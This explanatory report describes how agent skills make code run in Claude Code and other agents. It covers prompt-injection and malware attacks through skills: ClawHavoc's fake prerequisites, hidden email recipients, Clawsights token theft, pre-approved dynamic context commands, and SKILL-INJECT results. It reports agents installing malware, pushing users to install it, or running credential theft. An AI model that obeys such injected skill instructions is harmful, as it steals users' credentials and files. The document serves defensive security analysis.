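# Code execution instructions in agent skills: telling attacks from legitimate automation

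## What is an agent skill, and how can it make code run?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular task. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, search the web and run commands on a computer. Anthropic introduced the skill format in 2025 for its Claude models and released it as an open standard that December, so agents from several companies can now use the same skill. Authors publish skills on public sites called registries, such as ClawHub, for users to install, and programmers also share them in code repositories.

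Many skills cause code to run. For example, a skill that summarises a programmer's latest edits needs to retrieve them, and the easy way is a shell command, a line of text like those a person types into a terminal. A malicious skill can also use a shell command to steal the programmer's passwords. Any part of a skill that causes code to run is an execution instruction, whether the model runs the code or the program around the model does. This difference is important because the model can refuse an instruction only if it reads it before the code runs.

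### The folder and how an agent loads it

The open standard, Agent Skills' *Specification*, defines a skill as a directory containing a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with frontmatter, a metadata block of field names and values. The rest is the skill body, which contains the instructions in Markdown and has no format restrictions. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

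The standard has six frontmatter fields, of which only `name` and `description` are required. The description says what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. Three of the optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, and free-form metadata. The fourth, `allowed-tools`, is experimental and lists tools that may run without the user's approval. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". Both descriptions seem right, and each product fills the gaps in its own way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts twenty frontmatter fields.

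An agent loads its skills in stages to avoid carrying the full text of every skill through every conversation. At startup it loads only their names and descriptions, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), these go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. When a request seems to match a description, the model loads the whole body of that skill. The skill's other files stay on disk until the model needs them for the task. A user can also start a skill directly by typing its name after a slash.

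A model can run some of the files in a skill without reading them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms that includes a Python script for extracting the form fields. Claude can run that script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context, which saves tokens and gives the same result every time.

A user can also end up with a skill without deliberately installing it. Claude Code loads skills from the user's home directory, from plugins, and from a `.claude/skills/` folder inside any project the user opens. A cloned repository can therefore bring its own skills, as Datadog Security Labs pointed out in *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026). In a large repository, a package can contain skills that load only when Claude first accesses a file in that package, so someone who checks only the top-level folder may miss them.

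### The routes to execution

The table below describes Claude Code, which supports every route listed. Anthropic's documentation page on skills, *Extend Claude with skills*, covers most of these routes in detail.

| Route | Who runs it | When | With whose privileges | Can the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic context command: a shell command in the skill body that the program runs, putting the output in its place | Claude Code | After the user or the model invokes the skill, before the model reads the body | The user's | No, apart from one case in auto mode, described below |
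| A command in the text that the model chooses to run | The model requests it and Claude Code carries it out | While the model works on the task | The user's | Yes |
| A bundled script | Usually the model requests it; a dynamic context command can also start one | During the task, or before the model reads the body | The user's | Yes, if the model is the one starting it, though it may not have read the script |
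| An instruction to download and run something | The model requests it, or the user follows the instruction by hand | During the task, when the code arrives | The user's | Yes, but often without seeing the code |
| A hook: a shell command tied to an event in the session | Claude Code | Whenever the event occurs, from the skill's invocation until the session ends | The user's | No |

The fourth column never varies. Claude Code is a program that the user started, and whatever it starts inherits the user's account, with the user's files, saved logins and network access. A sandbox, which restricts Bash commands at the level of the operating system, narrows this if someone has switched it on. Without one, Anthropic warns, a Bash command that the user approves can write anywhere that the user's account can. (Bash is the usual shell on Linux, and the default for skills.)

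The "yes" entries in the last column are weaker than they look. A model can refuse a script by declining to start it, but a model that agrees may know little more about the script than its file name. With a download, even someone who reads the entire folder can't see the code, because it stays on another person's server until it is used and can change between downloads.

Hooks are the least visible of the routes. Claude Code runs them when a given event happens, such as just before the model uses a tool. A skill can declare hooks in its frontmatter, and Claude Code registers them when the skill starts. Besides running its own code, a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, force a permission prompt, or skip the prompt and let the call proceed. Anthropic says that for hooks in settings files and plugins, a rule that denies the call or requires a prompt still overrides the hook's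 approval.

### A dynamic context command, step by step

The first example in Anthropic's documentation is a skill named summarize-changes, which summarises the edits a programmer has made but not yet committed (recorded in the project's history with the version-control program git). The body has a heading, then a line with the command `git diff HEAD`, then instructions to summarise the changes above in two or three bullet points, list any risks such as missing error handling, and say that there are no uncommitted changes if the diff is empty. The skill's author makes the command run by writing it in backticks with an exclamation mark directly in front. This marked-up text is the placeholder.

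Suppose a programmer has raised a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 and asks, "What did I change?"

1. The model matches the question to the skill's description and invokes the skill. Typing `/summarize-changes` would have the same effect.
2. Claude Code finds the placeholder in SKILL.md and checks the command against the user's permission rules. `git diff HEAD` only reads, so it passes without anyone's approval.
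3. Claude Code runs the command in the session's current directory. Git prints the difference between the files on disk and the last commit: the old timeout line with a minus sign in front, the new one with a plus.
4. Claude Code puts that output where the placeholder stood.
5. The model receives the finished text, which consists of a heading, the changed lines and some instructions about "the changes above". The command itself is gone.
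6. The model writes the summary.

In this case the arrangement is harmless, and it means the model doesn't have to fetch the diff. But the command runs at step 3, and the model can't refuse until step 5. A refusal would come too late to stop a hostile command, which is the central warning in the Datadog Security Labs article.

If a command fails, Claude Code aborts the whole invocation, not just the one placeholder, and the model never sees the skill. Search and comparison commands get some leeway, because an exit code of 1 from them often means only that a search found nothing. By default, each command has two minutes to finish.

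### Where a placeholder counts

Claude Code recognises the inline form only when the exclamation mark is at the start of a line or directly after whitespace. In `` KEY=!`cmd` `` the exclamation mark follows an equals sign, so the text is left unchanged and nothing runs. To run several commands in a row, authors use a fenced code block with an exclamation mark right after the three opening backticks. Anyone checking skills needs both rules, because a search for an exclamation mark and backtick anywhere in the file will also match text that can't run, and a search for the inline form alone will miss the blocks.

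Claude Code also makes only one pass, over the original file. It inserts each command's output as plain text and does not scan that output for further placeholders. Another of Anthropic's examples, pr-summary, uses dynamic context commands to fetch a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) and its comments. On a public project, strangers can write those comments. If Claude Code scanned the output, a stranger could put a placeholder in a comment and have it execute on the machine of the next person to use the skill, with no model involved. The single pass prevents this, but it does not protect against a plain-English comment addressed to the model.

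### Live in one product, inert in another

Dynamic context commands are a Claude Code extension to the open standard. Anthropic notes that they do not work in claude.ai chat or through the API, which other software uses to call the model. The same summarize-changes file therefore runs a command on the user's machine in Claude Code but provides no diff in claude.ai chat. A user on the forum of Cursor, a rival code editor, requested the same syntax in a post titled *Dynamic context injection in Agent Skills*, which implies that Cursor did not support it at the time.

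Claude Code can sync skills from a user's claude.ai account, but since version 2.1.228 it never runs the dynamic context commands in those skills on the user's machine. A setting can switch off the commands in most other skills too. Hooks are also local, because `hooks` is not among the standard's six fields and claude.ai rejects uploads containing any other field with an error.

Whether a skill runs code when it loads therefore depends on the product, the version and where the skill came from. A test in claude.ai chat doesn't show what the skill will do in Claude Code.

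### Permission prompts, allowed-tools and workspace trust

When a skill tells an agent to run a command, the permission system determines whether the user must approve it first. In Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only access and asks before running most commands. The prompt shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself (`npm test`), and a choice of answers, including one that stops Claude Code from asking about such commands again. A built-in set of read-only commands runs without a prompt, but it excludes commands that fetch things from the web, such as `curl` and `wget`.

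Users and organisations can write permission rules in advance. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so writing in a skill body that the user has already approved everything does not change what Claude Code permits.

Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips the prompts altogether, but Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

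A permission prompt covers the command it shows, but not everything that command does. If the user approves a Python script, the script can open files on its own, and the rules that block Claude's file tools from certain paths don't apply to it.

Dynamic context commands follow stricter rules and never prompt the user for approval. Outside auto mode, the skill aborts if no rule allows the command and it is not on the read-only list. In auto mode, Claude Code usually loads the skill anyway and adds an instruction telling Claude to run the command first. Claude's attempt then goes through the normal checks. This is the exception in the table, where a command without prior approval reaches the model before it runs.

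Prior approval is therefore the thing to check, and a skill's author can write it into the same skill as the command. The `allowed-tools` field lists tools that Claude may use without asking during the turn in which the skill starts, and the grant lapses with the user's next message. It also covers dynamic context commands. Summarize-changes needs no such field because its command only reads, whereas pr-summary pre-approves every command that begins with `gh`, the GitHub command-line program. A chart-drawing skill in the documentation pre-approves only one script from its own folder, but `Bash(*)` is equally valid and approves every Bash command. Any deny or ask rules the user has written still override the field.

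The workspace trust dialog, which appears when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted, does not prevent this. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code applies a project skill's `allowed-tools` field even in a non-interactive run in a folder that nobody has trusted. According to an earlier version, the field took effect only after the user accepted the dialog. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the program or corrected the page. Non-interactive runs are common in automated jobs, and Anthropic has described trust verification as disabled in them, so nobody is asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic advises reviewing the `allowed-tools` lines in a repository before running Claude Code there.

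The dialog does block a project skill folder that is also a plugin with its own hooks and servers. Other products apply restrictions earlier. For example, CoCo Desktop, an agent application from the data company Snowflake, disables project skills and hooks until the user trusts the workspace.

### Prompt injection, and why skills strain the defence

Prompt injection is the insertion of text by an attacker to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions, a definition close to Anthropic's. The usual defence starts by treating text from users and operators as instructions and text from web pages, emails and documents as data. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's mail, the model should treat the order as information about the page and not follow it.

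A skill doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. It is a file, quite possibly written by a stranger, so by origin it looks like data, but its purpose is to give the model instructions. According to *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), the body reaches the model in the response to a tool call, the same channel that carries search results and file contents, but then works as "injected instructions" that guide what Claude does. The description has an even more privileged position, in the system prompt. Ignoring every instruction found in a file would protect a model from malicious skills but also prevent it from using legitimate ones.

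Datadog Security Labs says that language models cannot tell trusted instructions from attacker-controlled text, though it grants that training helps them recognise malicious intent. The first claim may not be true of all models, but that hardly matters for skills. Honest and hostile skills come from the same folder in the same kind of file, so even a model that could identify the source of every sentence would still have to judge the content.

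A skill can become dangerous in two ways. Its author, or someone who alters it later, can write an instruction that makes the agent act against its user, which is an injected payload. Or the author can write in good faith but leave an opening for outside input, which makes the skill exploitable. The pr-summary skill shows how easily the second can happen. Its dynamic context commands paste pull request comments directly into the skill body, so the model receives the author's text and the commenters' text in one message, with little more than a label between them.

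## Why do authors build execution into skills on purpose?

Anthropic could have written pr-summary without dynamic context commands. The body would then contain plain-English instructions to fetch the pull request and summarise it, and Claude would run the same GitHub commands as ordinary tool calls. That version would work in any product that gives the agent a shell, and the model would see each command before running it.

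*Dynamic context injection in Agent Skills*, a user's feature request to Cursor, describes the problems with leaving the step to the agent. It is slower and uses extra tokens, and the agent may skip the step, run the wrong command, or guess from whatever files happen to be open. Guessing is the worst of these because the result can read just like a real summary. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports that skills often fail to improve results, partly because a model can load a skill and then not follow it.

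Authors also bundle scripts to make a skill's results more reliable. If a skill only describes a procedure, the model has to write the code, and it may write it differently each time. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, points out that the output is then only as reliable as the code the agent generates. An author who bundles a script writes the code once and can test it, and the library's contributor guide requires a test suite for every skill that has scripts. Nous Research's *Creating Skills*, the authoring guide for the company's Hermes Agent, gives similar advice on handling structured data: "don't expect the LLM to write parsers inline every time".

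Fixed code can also be much faster. Chen and colleagues built an experimental system that detects when a skill keeps producing the same code with only the inputs changed, and turns that code into a function that runs without the model. This cut latency by a factor of 19 to 50. The gain applies only to code that recurs in a fixed form, but many skills contain such code. One of their examples is a weather skill whose web requests differ only in the city, the day and the output format.

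Sometimes the exact command matters more than speed. Anthropic advises authors to give a precise script when an operation is fragile. Its example skill, for a database migration, tells Claude to run exactly the given command, with its verification and backup options on, and not to modify it. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) repeats the advice. The same wording would suit an attacker, who also needs a command run exactly as written.

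### What breaks when someone deletes the command

The body of **pr-summary** has three dynamic context commands, which fetch the diff, the comments and the names of the changed files, followed by a one-line request to summarise "this pull request". The frontmatter sends the skill to a subagent, a separate agent that cannot see the user's conversation. If someone deletes the commands, the subagent receives three empty labels and a request to summarise an unidentified pull request. It could probably recover, since the skill still pre-approves GitHub commands, which can usually find the pull request from the current branch, but the user would again be relying on the agent to take the right steps.

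The summarize-changes skill could fail less visibly without its `git diff HEAD` line. Its instructions cover the case of an empty diff, so a model that follows them literally when the diff is missing could tell a programmer with a day's uncommitted work that nothing has changed. It is safer to tell the model that the output is missing. When someone disables dynamic context commands in Claude Code's settings, the program replaces each one with a notice that policy has disabled it, which gives the model a reason not to report an empty diff.

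The body of the `render-chart` skill is one sentence telling Claude to run `render.sh`, a script in the skill's own folder, on a CSV file (a table saved as plain text). Without it, only the name and description remain. These still indicate that Claude should draw a chart, but it would presumably write its own plotting code, with a different result each time.

The `allowed-tools` rule, which pre-approves only this script, is separate from the instruction to run it. Without the rule, the chart still appears, but in manual mode the user has to approve the command first. Claude Code versions before 2.1.129 accidentally behaved this way even with the rule present, because they did not fill in the folder's location in the rule, so it never matched the command.

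An agent can also write execution instructions for later agents. Claude Code has two skills, `/run` and `/verify`, that start an application to check a change. The agent normally works out how to start it from the project type and files such as the README, but Anthropic says this becomes unreliable when the project needs something unusual, such as a database or a multi-step build. A third skill, `/run-skill-generator`, therefore has the agent get the application running once from a clean environment and save what worked as a new skill in the repository. The new skill includes the install commands, the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) and the launch script.

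If someone deletes those commands, agents have to rediscover them on every run, and the user pays for the extra output. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in two tasks by removing a library that a skill needed. The success rates of two Qwen models fell to between 33% and 67%, and the models produced two to four times more output on failed workarounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time, but it produced 56–69% more output because it had to diagnose the problem and install the library itself.

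`/verify` can also record its own recipe, and if that file is at the top level of a repository, it replaces the bundled `/verify`. Someone auditing a repository may therefore find machine-written skills that install packages, set environment variables and override a built-in skill, all of which can be legitimate. Claude edits the recorded file only after the file has made a run go wrong. Earlier versions included an instruction to add anything Claude had learned, which caused frequent merge conflicts.

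Some skills exist for their side effects. Anthropic's example deploy skill tells Claude to run the tests, build the application, push it to the deployment target and verify that the deployment succeeded. Those four steps are the skill's only instructions, and none is written as a literal shell command, so a filter that removed shell commands would leave the skill unchanged.

### How careful authors limit execution

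Deploy is also the clearest case for limiting who can start a skill. Its frontmatter has `disable-model-invocation: true`, so only the user can invoke it. Anthropic explains, "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." The setting keeps the skill's description out of the model's context. If Claude tries to invoke the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells Claude not to reproduce the steps another way. Similarly, installing a scheduled skill in Hermes Agent only adds a suggestion to a list, and nothing runs on a schedule until the user accepts it.

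Anthropic's commit example adds narrow permissions. It pre-approves `git add`, `git commit` and `git status` but not `git push`, which would send the commit to a server. Other examples in the same documentation are looser. Pr-summary only needs to view a pull request, but it pre-approves every `gh` command, including those that merge or close one. Codebase-visualizer runs one bundled Python script to draw a map of a project, but its rule, `Bash(python3 *)`, approves any Python program. The rule could have named the script, as the one in render-chart does. People copy examples from documentation, so many honest skills will have broad rules.

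Even a narrow `allowed-tools` rule doesn't confine the skill, because Claude can still call every other tool under the user's normal permissions. To remove tools, an author has to use a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, which applies until the user's next message.

Careful authors also put the code in the skill's folder instead of telling the agent to download it, so a reviewer can read what will run. The script in codebase-visualizer uses only Python's built-in libraries, so the agent doesn't have to install anything. Nous Research also asks authors to prefer standard libraries and to document how to install anything else.

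Bundled code can still be unsafe, though. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of containing at least one vulnerability, compared with skills that contain only instructions. The count includes careless practices, such as depending on a package without pinning its version, as well as deliberate attacks, so the figure partly measures sloppiness.

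### Other ways to supply live data

The Cursor request would copy Claude Code's syntax and add safeguards. Cursor would apply its existing checks on shell commands, either skills would have to opt in or organisations could switch the feature off, and the editor would truncate long output. Skill authors would lose very little, because they could still use the whole shell. Without the feature, an editor can't guarantee that live data reaches the model, but the model can still refuse each command.

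Hermes Agent has the feature but leaves it off by default. Nous Research warns that any such command runs on the user's machine without approval. If a user turns it on, each command can run for ten seconds by default and return up to 4,000 characters. Community skills from the project's hub never run these commands on loading, even if the user has turned the setting on and forced the installation. The user's own skills, bundled skills, and skills from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face collections can run them.

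Honest community authors therefore can't use the feature in skills they share with strangers, which seems a reasonable restriction. The output cap is more of a problem, because Hermes Agent cuts off long diffs and a review can miss a bug in the missing part. If a command fails, Hermes Agent leaves a short error marker in the text and loads the skill anyway, whereas Claude Code would abort. Hermes Agent also runs the commands from the skill's own folder, not from the user's project. If someone copied summarize-changes to Hermes Agent unchanged, `git diff HEAD` would show the changes in whatever repository contains the skill, or fail if there isn't one.

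*sgr-agent-tools*, a library for building agents, fills placeholders in skills without using the shell. A placeholder can show a folder tree, list a folder, read a file, search for text, or give the workspace's date and time. Any other command produces an error message. The library fills at most ten placeholders each time it processes a skill body and cuts each result at 2,000 characters. Its placeholders put the backtick before the exclamation mark, the reverse of Claude Code's order, so neither program recognises the other's placeholders.

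With only these five commands, an author can't write a placeholder that deletes a file or sends one to a server. But the author loses `git diff`, the pull request and the test results, which are the main reasons people give for wanting the feature. The read command is also still a risk, because it can put any file that the host program exposes into the model's prompt, including one that contains passwords.

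### How many skills run code

Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) reports hundreds of skills in active use inside the company, but not how many run code. Other studies provide counts for public skills. Chen and colleagues looked for code in skills with more than 100 downloads, which they classified with the help of a language model. Cao, Lu and colleagues' *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) checked software-engineering skills for commands in SKILL.md and separately for executable files. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers skills that programmers keep in their own repositories. *SkillsBench* (2026) has the largest sample, with files copied from every source repository that was still reachable.

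| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 15,063 from ClawHub and skills.sh, published April 2026 | Shell commands, API calls or script fragments | 75% |
| Cao and colleagues | 11,497 from four registries, collected by June 2026 | Commands in SKILL.md | 79.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | The same 11,497 | A script, code library or application as the skill's main form | 13.6% |
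| *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* | 601 in 158 repositories, published February 2026 | A scripts folder | 7.8% |
| *SkillsBench* | 767,430, copied in 2026 | Any file besides SKILL.md | 40.1% |
| *Scientific Agent Skills* | 163 in one library, September 2026 | Files in a scripts folder | 64% |

Commands in the text are much more common than bundled code, except in the curated scientific library. The *SkillsBench* figure is only an upper limit for bundled code, since the extra files are often documentation. Liu and colleagues' December 2025 data suggest about 11 scripts per 100 skills, but this is probably too low because they had already discarded over 90% of the scripts they collected, mostly as duplicates.

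These figures don't count dynamic context commands separately, and some of the commands in skill files are examples that no agent will run. Popular skills and software-engineering skills may also contain more commands than other skills. Still, a check that treated every shell command as suspicious would flag roughly three out of four of the most downloaded skills.

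## How are execution instructions used as an attack, and do models refuse them?

Many legitimate skills depend on other software, so users expect a "Prerequisites" section that lists something to install. In late January 2026, a few accounts began uploading skills whose prerequisite was malware to ClawHub. The security company Koi exposed the campaign in its report *ClawHavoc* (2026), which gave the campaign its name.

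ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and messages. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

### ClawHavoc and the false prerequisite

A skill called Yahoo Finance is typical of the campaign. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the package contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged it. The danger was in SKILL.md, which required a helper program before first use. For Windows, the instructions linked to a password-protected archive on GitHub that contained a trojan. For macOS, they linked to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded a script from the attackers' server, and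 the script downloaded and ran the malware.

Koi identified the macOS program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, the SSH keys that log a user in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026, Trend Micro, another security company, examined a variant that displayed a fake dialog box asking for the Mac's password, then collected and uploaded documents, notes and stored credentials.

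Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group in Koi's first count, with 111 skills, followed by YouTube utilities with 57. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation often ran to 500–700 lines, and Antiy CERT suspects that the attackers used AI to write it. Antiy CERT also suggests that technically skilled people fell for the trick because they are used to complicated set-ups for AI tools, so one more helper program doesn't look strange.

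The attack works whether the user or the agent follows the instructions. In Trend Micro's tests, OpenClaw visited the download page by itself. With Claude Opus 4.5, it then detected the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, a much older model, it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install a "driver". The repeated prompts may be more worrying than the silent installation, because they come from an assistant the user trusts.

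Several companies counted the malicious skills, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* also dated the uploads.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covered | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 27–29 January | New uploads | 28 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 31 January – 2 February | New uploads | 386 |
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341, of which 335 belonged to ClawHavoc |
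| VirusTotal | 2 February | More than 3,016 skills | "Hundreds", including 314 from one account |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | At least 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |

Koi's figures are the easiest to interpret because they have a clear denominator. About 12% of the registry was malicious at the start of February and just under 8% two weeks later, when the registry had almost quadrupled. An OpenClaw agent took part in the first audit and narrates the report, but a human researcher validated every finding. VirusTotal's count of "hundreds" is vaguer because its scanner also flagged skills that were insecure but not malicious.

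Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages in Antiy CERT's count, and one of them, hightower6eu, also had 314 skills in VirusTotal's count. It is much less clear how many people they harmed. Sixty packages still available on 5 February had a total of 14,285 downloads, but a download could cause an infection only if a person or agent then carried out the installation step.

ClawHub removed many of the skills and began screening new ones. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, reviewed the registry between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same false prerequisite with a new server and a different password stealer. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

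### Malicious skills outside ClawHub

ClawHub was an open registry in the middle of an attack, so its figures are a poor guide to skills in general. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a wider sample of 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that mainly index public GitHub repositories. Earlier work, including *Agent Skills in the Wild*, had found risky patterns in many skills without establishing which were deliberate. Liu, Chen and colleagues aimed to confirm attacks by running the suspicious skills.

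The team first searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or downloads and runs a script. They used regular expressions (rules for matching text) to search the scripts, and GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, hide something or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.

The researchers then ran every candidate in an isolated container with decoy passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Each skill ran several times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit. They found suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as a decoy key leaving the container or a connection to a server that the documentation didn't mention.

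Two authors independently reviewed those 762 skills, comparing the logs and code with the documentation. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal behaviour looks alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. They never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they missed some behaviour in the skills they did run because of the time limit. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the limit. An unfired trigger isn't necessarily malicious, so this figure is weak evidence of how many attacks the study missed. A further 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the same share held across all unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 80 such skills.

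The total may also be too high. The registries removed all 157 skills, which the paper treats as independent confirmation, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware. Other researchers have since re-labelled the 157 skills, so the total is better treated as a reported figure than as settled.

Even allowing for this, 0.16% is far below the 12% Koi found on ClawHub. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the mass uploads to ClawHub began on 31 January. The two studies also used different registries, and Liu's team required suspicious behaviour at runtime before confirming a skill.

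### Code or written instructions?

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills. They found 84.2% of these in SKILL.md, 8.5% in script files, and the rest in configuration files and elsewhere. They conclude that natural language is the main attack surface.

SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose, which qualifies that conclusion. Only 209 of the 632 vulnerabilities (33.1%) belong to the types that the paper classes as instruction-level attacks, such as overriding the user's instructions or steering the agent's decisions. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the 532 vulnerabilities in that file were of other types. The most common type overall, with 159 instances, was remote script execution, the download-and-run step seen in ClawHavoc. A scanner that reads only script files would miss most of these attacks, but many of them still involve a recognisable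 command.

Most of the skills in the study fall into two groups. In 110 skills, the attack downloads and runs a remote script without trying to override the agent's instructions. In 16, it overrides the instructions without using a remote script. Only eight skills do both.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, with each skill impersonating a different brand. Every copy promised that the user's credentials would never leave the machine, but installed a script from a remote server. Download-and-run attacks appear dominant partly because of this publisher, without which the group of 110 could shrink to as few as 25.

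The attacks on the agent's instructions are fewer but harder to detect by looking for dangerous code. One email skill told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. A Slack skill forbade the agent to use the tool for asking its user a question. Antivirus software would not recognise anything in either instruction.

### Clawsights and the GitHub token

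Clawsights was a leaderboard for Claude Code users. To join, a user installed a skill from the project's public GitHub repository, and the agent followed the skill's steps. In the first step, the agent retrieved the user's GitHub token, a credential that lets software act on the user's behalf. In the fifth step, it sent the token to the Clawsights server along with the user's Claude Code usage report. Depending on the token's permissions, anyone who held it could read the user's private repositories and access other material on GitHub.

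The upload could look legitimate, because a leaderboard has to receive statistics and its operator may want proof of who sent them. But a token allows much more than proof of identity, and Datadog Security Labs, which found the skill, treats the upload as credential theft. Its article does not show what the operators did with any tokens, so extreme carelessness is hard to rule out, though the user is equally exposed either way.

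The researchers copied the skill, changing only the upload address so that any token would go to a domain they controlled. They ran it in Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at maximum reasoning. The model identified the theft, explained it and refused to continue. In later tests, Opus 4.7 consistently ran the same modified copy without noticing the problem.

Datadog Security Labs published both results in May 2026 and warned readers not to treat them as a guarantee about any model version. This is not a controlled comparison, because the article doesn't report the number of runs or the reasoning setting for Opus 4.7. The results still suggest that a newer version may run instructions an older one refused, which matters to anyone who tested a skill against one model and then upgraded.

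### When refusal comes too late

The researchers also rewrote the Clawsights skill so that the same two acts no longer depended on the model. One dynamic context command retrieved the token and another uploaded it. A line in the frontmatter pre-approved every Bash command.

When the researchers invoked this version, Claude Code ran both commands while preparing the text for the model. By the time Opus received the result and replied, "I'm not going to execute this skill," the upload had already run. When the researchers pointed this out, Opus's reply praised the attack.

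Dynamic context commands normally run before the model reads the text, so even a model that recognised every attack would have been too late to stop them. The model also saw the commands' output instead of the commands themselves, so most of the evidence was missing from the text it judged.

The attack also depended on the pre-approval line. Without that or some other approval, Claude Code would not have run the upload before the model saw it. In the original version of Clawsights, a user in manual mode could have refused the upload at the permission prompt, even after the model had tried to run it.

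A late refusal can also do harm, because a user who reads that Claude declined to run a skill has no obvious reason to revoke a stolen token, and the attacker can keep using it. After a refusal, the user needs to check whether the skill contained dynamic context commands and what they did. Datadog Security Labs recommends that organisations record which processes ran, what they accessed and where they connected, because the model's account may be wrong.

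### How often do models refuse? The SKILL-INJECT benchmark

Datadog's tests covered one skill and two models. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which added malicious instructions to 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills. The benchmark has 202 injection-task pairs, 76 with obvious injections and 126 with context-dependent ones.

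An obvious injection is an instruction so clearly harmful that no agent should ever carry it out, such as deleting the user's files or sending phishing links to every contact. It may still be worded to look legitimate. For example, the general guidelines in a skill for Python projects include a "data security" procedure that encrypts the user's documents, sends the passwords to an outside server and deletes the originals.

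A context-dependent injection could be legitimate in the right setting. The paper's main example is a PowerPoint skill with an added instruction to back up each edited presentation to a central server. The wording doesn't show whether the server belongs to the user's employer, which would make this an ordinary backup, or to an attacker, which would make it theft.

Liu and colleagues describe a very similar skill in their collection. It is a near-exact copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that call a "backup" script. They present it as an attack, but it may be a research sample that a registry indexed from GitHub, since its name includes the word "Injected" and its script has the same file name as one in the benchmark.

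Each agent ran inside its usual program (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI) in an isolated container. Another model checked the output, the files and the command history to decide whether the agent had carried out the injection. For context-dependent injections, the researchers repeated the test with a policy in the agent's standing instructions that either prohibited or authorised the act. The models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025.

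The table gives the share of cases in which each agent carried out the injected instruction. Lower is better, except in the last column, where the policy allowed the action and the agent should have complied.

| Model | Obvious | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, prohibited | Context-dependent, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
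| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |

These percentages are approximate because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives a range of 41% to 79% for context-dependent injections without a policy, but its detailed results range from 8.6% to 67.6%. The detailed results also fit 139 context-dependent cases, but the benchmark description gives 126. The broad pattern probably holds despite these discrepancies, but small differences between models may not.

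The risk is serious even with the better results. Opus 4.5 carried out roughly one obvious injection in six. GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, carried out more than twice as many as GPT-5.2. Neither the company nor the generation is therefore enough to predict how safely a model will behave.

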